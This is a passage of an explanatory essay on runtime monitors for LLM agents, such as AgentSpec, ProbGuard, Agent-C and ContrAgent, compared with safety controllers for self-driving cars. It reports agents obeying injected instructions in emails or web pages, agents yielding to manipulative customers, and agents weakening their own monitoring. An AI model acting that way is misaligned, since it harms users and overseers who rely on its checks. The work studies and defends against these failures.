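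A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but the vehicle would never reach its destination. A second theorem addresses this problem by showing that the advanced controller keeps full control if it proposes only recoverable commands, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

The method still depends on an accurate model of the vehicle, because the module checks whether a plan is safe only by simulating it. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this requirement too burdensome, since conventional control theory also needs such a model. Their argument is fair for an aircraft, but the requirement is much harder to meet for an agent that deals with people.

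### From traffic rules to tool calls

Researchers at Singapore Management University had already made simulated cars obey traffic laws when they turned to LLM agents. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing rules for both. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response to enforce. Their first example is for an agent that can transfer money:

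```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before any transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, the agent must wait for the user's approval. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out an action chosen in advance, or have the language model reconsider. The rules for cars have the same format. When the vehicle ahead is less than 10 m away, for example, one rule changes the distances the planner must keep when following, yielding and overtaking.

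This is the most direct evidence that a driving method carries over to LLM agents, because the same language worked for cars, household robots and agents that write code. The evidence is weakest for cars. Wang and colleagues used eight scenarios in the Apollo simulator in which the driving software had broken a traffic law, caused a collision or got stuck. The software complied in every run with the rules in place. But the rules and the scenarios came from an earlier project on repairing the same violations, so the test doesn't show how the rules would work in new situations.

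The test of coding agents was larger, with 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, the code did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those two, the rules flagged 91 per cent, which fits the paper's claim of over 90 per cent. The researchers then acted as the user and approved 58 of the flagged programs because they judged them harmless. The rules therefore flagged most of the risky code, but the final decision was made by a careful expert, and a busy user might approve everything.

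Without the rules, the household robot, which also ran on a language model, carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions in a category. With the rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. One rule prevented 96 dangerous cases by letting the robot pour liquid only onto things on a list of those that may get wet, so it can water a houseplant but can't pour water over a laptop.

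### Rules that a language model writes

People wrote all of those rules by hand, but Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write some. The o1 rules caught 87.26 per cent of the risky programs in code the model had not seen. For household robots, the rules had a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent. Precision is normally the share of blocked actions that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous actions that the rules blocked. By those definitions, the rules missed about 29 of every 100 dangerous actions. However, the paper also describes 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which would be the recall, so the true miss rate is unclear.

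Some of o1's rules were too strict and others too lenient. It turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a rule against all pouring, including watering plants. Another rule did not treat heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Its driving rules worked in five of the eight scenarios, but they gave the wrong response to traffic lights and applied a speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. Its collision rule made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule lets the car slow down, follow or overtake.

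Newer models seem to do better at writing formal rules when the policy is clear. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned a shop's written policy into formal rules. An agent did exactly as well with these rules as with ones written by experts. The shop's policy already specified what the agent must do and when, while an instruction like "pour liquids safely" leaves most of those decisions to whoever writes the rule.

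### Predicting trouble

An AgentSpec rule usually takes effect just before a forbidden action, which may be too late. *ProbGuard*, which the same group co-wrote, gives the example of a household robot that is cooking dinner when someone asks it to fetch a parcel. The robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving the kitchen doesn't break this rule, but it makes a violation more likely.

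ProbGuard estimates that likelihood with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A state is a combination of simple facts, such as "stove on, robot outside the kitchen, less than ten minutes gone". The software counts how often each state followed another in recorded runs. In the example, the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, or about 17 per cent. The software also adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that one that never occurred in the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero.

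Suppose that at each step a robot outside the kitchen has a 70 per cent chance of returning to turn off the stove, a 20 per cent chance of staying out safely, and a 10 per cent chance of passing the ten-minute limit. If p is the probability that it eventually passes the limit, then p = 0.1 + 0.2p, so p is 12.5 per cent. The probability of staying safe is therefore 87.5 per cent. If the owner has set a threshold of 90 per cent, ProbGuard intervenes, although the robot has not yet passed the limit.

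It can intervene by halting the robot or by adding a warning to the language model's prompt. In tests on household tasks, the results were:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |

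Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent and kept 80.4 per cent of the original task completion. Halting the robot at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent, but it then completed only about a sixth as many tasks as before. Warnings are the better choice where failures are everyday mishaps, but they would be a poor choice where a failure rate of one in seven is unacceptable.

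The group ran the same software on simulated cars. With a threshold of 30 per cent, it warned before every violation and raised no false alarms in safe runs. The earliest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead, but in one collision scenario the warning came only 0.34 seconds ahead. A car at 20 m/s travels about 7 m in that time, so the warning came too late for braking to help. Raising the threshold to 70 per cent moved the earliest warning to 38.66 seconds ahead, but every safe run then set off a false alarm.

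RSS assumes the worst case, so it doesn't need probability estimates. ProbGuard does, and its estimates could be quite far off. By the paper's calculation, being 95 per cent sure that an estimate is within ten percentage points of the true value requires at least 185 recorded runs, but the experiments used 30 per scenario. The Markov chain also ignores how the robot reached its current state. A robot that has gone to fetch a parcel may take longer to return than one that has gone to close a window, but if both are outside the kitchen with the stove on, the model treats them alike.

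### Rules about the order of actions

Agent-C, a tool that Kamath and colleagues presented in December 2025, lets developers write rules about the sequence of an agent's actions, such as "before showing an order, find the user by email and confirm that the order is theirs". A rule can also require a later action, such as "after opening a file, close it".

Before each tool call, Agent-C uses a solver to check whether the session could still satisfy all the rules if the call went ahead. This closely resembles the test for a recoverable command. An agent may open a file, since it can still close it later, but it may not show an order to a stranger, since no later action would make that acceptable. If the solver rejects a call, the language model has to produce another. However, the black-box architecture stores a plan for reaching safety, while Agent-C establishes only that a permitted continuation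 exists, which the agent still has to find.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, with simulated customers. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the shop's policy in 93 per cent of the tasks and the airline's in 70 per cent. The researchers also wrote 17 tasks for the shop in which a customer tries to get the agent to break the rules, for example by demanding a refund to a different account. The unmonitored model did the harm the customer wanted in 5 of these. With Agent-C, every agent followed the policy in every task, and none did any harm. Sonnet's success rate also rose slightly, to 80 per cent for the shop and 44 per cent for the airline.

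*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) describes similar work. Its tool, ContrAgent, divides each rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For instance, if a shop's policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent must get approval before any refund and stay within the refund limit. If the limit is $42, the tool blocks a $50 refund even after approval. When something goes wrong, the division shows whether the agent or its surroundings failed, much as RSS helps to settle who caused a crash.

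They compared several kinds of supervision on 280 tasks from banks, hotels, libraries and other services. Some tasks were permitted and others forbidden:

| Supervision | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

The contracts blocked nearly all forbidden tasks without making the agent refuse legitimate requests. With a weaker agent, they still blocked 98 per cent of forbidden tasks, while the share blocked by the policy in the prompt fell to 45 per cent. This is strong evidence for fixed rules where the permitted procedure is already written down.

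### What full compliance means

Agent-C never carries out a call that breaks a rule it has been given, so its perfect score for complying with those rules was guaranteed unless the software had a bug. The task success rates are more informative, and they show that an agent can follow every rule and still fail more than half of an airline's tasks.

A perfect score also depends on who writes the rules. Kamath and colleagues wrote AgentSpec rules for the same shop and airline, and agents using them complied in only 65 to 86 per cent of ordinary tasks. One difference is that Agent-C's rules can refer to the shop's records, such as who owns an order. Kamath and colleagues were also testing a competing tool, so AgentSpec's inventors might have done better. Either way, AgentSpec's success in its own driving tests did not predict how well it would work in a shop.

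To measure how much a set of rules can leave out, Xiao and colleagues ran their contracts on 5,435 recorded sessions in which an agent had done something unsafe. The contracts detected 75.1 per cent of these sessions, and correcting the most influential measurement raised the rate only to 75.4 per cent. Nearly all the misses came from the same gap in specifications described earlier, because no contract covered what the agent had done.

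A rule can also matter far less than its effect on a score suggests. In another benchmark, Xiao and colleagues measured how often an agent got the right result four times in a row without breaking a rule. Claude 3.7 scored zero in all three domains, mainly because in nearly every successful session it broke a rule against writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores were 59, 26 and 19 per cent.

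A monitor can enforce rules only about events that it can detect. ContrAgent checks tool calls. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that hid instructions in an email or a web page, the contracts reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. In 82 per cent of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call. In some of these, the harm was in the text of its reply. An RSS monitor's task is easier because every collision involves the positions and speeds that it measures.

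ContrAgent also relies on the surrounding software to report events accurately, and Xiao and colleagues leave it to others to protect those reports. This matters because AI agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring.

### What replaces pulling over

A parked car can safely repeat its last command forever. The equivalent for an agent is to do nothing, which is safe only if it has left nothing half done. If ProbGuard halts the cooking robot while it is fetching the parcel, the stove stays on. Switching off the stove remotely, which *ProbGuard* also suggests, would be better, but someone must have connected the stove and chosen that response in advance.

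How often halting leaves a problem behind can't be determined from the published scores. At ProbGuard's strictest setting, the robot finished about 10 per cent of its tasks and behaved unsafely in about 3 per cent. In at least 87 per cent of tasks, it therefore neither finished nor behaved unsafely, but the scores don't show what state the kitchen was in.

If an agent stops after taking money out of one account and before putting it into another, the money is in neither. Databases avoid this by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. A company can use transactions for its own records, but they can't bring back a parcel that has left the warehouse. ContrAgent can keep a tool's result from reaching the agent, but as Xiao and colleagues note, this doesn't undo what the tool did.

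Some tasks become unsafe because the agent stops. For example, a shop may require a confirmation after every refund. If the confirmation is missing at the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent, and records a violation if the agent still doesn't send it. Similarly, Agent-C can end a session with an error before all required calls are made. Both tools can prevent a forbidden action, but they can't make an unreliable agent carry out a required one. Ordinary software could send a standard confirmation instead, which would be much closer to a car's baseline controller.

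Having the language model reconsider keeps the agent more useful, but the fallback is then the same unverified model that caused the problem. The black-box architecture allows an unverified fallback only because the decision module checks each plan before the vehicle follows it. The robot can ignore ProbGuard's warnings. Asking a person is safer if that person is available, understands the situation and has enough time.

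Engineers could apply the black-box idea more directly by requiring an agent to have a checked fallback plan before every step that is hard to reverse. Suppose an agent is booking a trip for someone who still needs a visa. The monitor would let the agent reserve a flight that it can cancel for free until Friday, because the stored fallback is to cancel, but would reject a non-refundable ticket until the visa arrives. If the visa hasn't arrived by Friday, ordinary software cancels the flight, whatever the agent proposes. The cancellation deadline is like a car's braking distance, since it marks the last point at which recovery is possible.

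This would work for bookings, file changes and many purchases, provided the airline honours its terms and someone has recorded which actions the agent can reverse. A message can't be taken back once someone has read it, so the monitor has to judge it before the agent sends it, which requires a rule about what the message may say.
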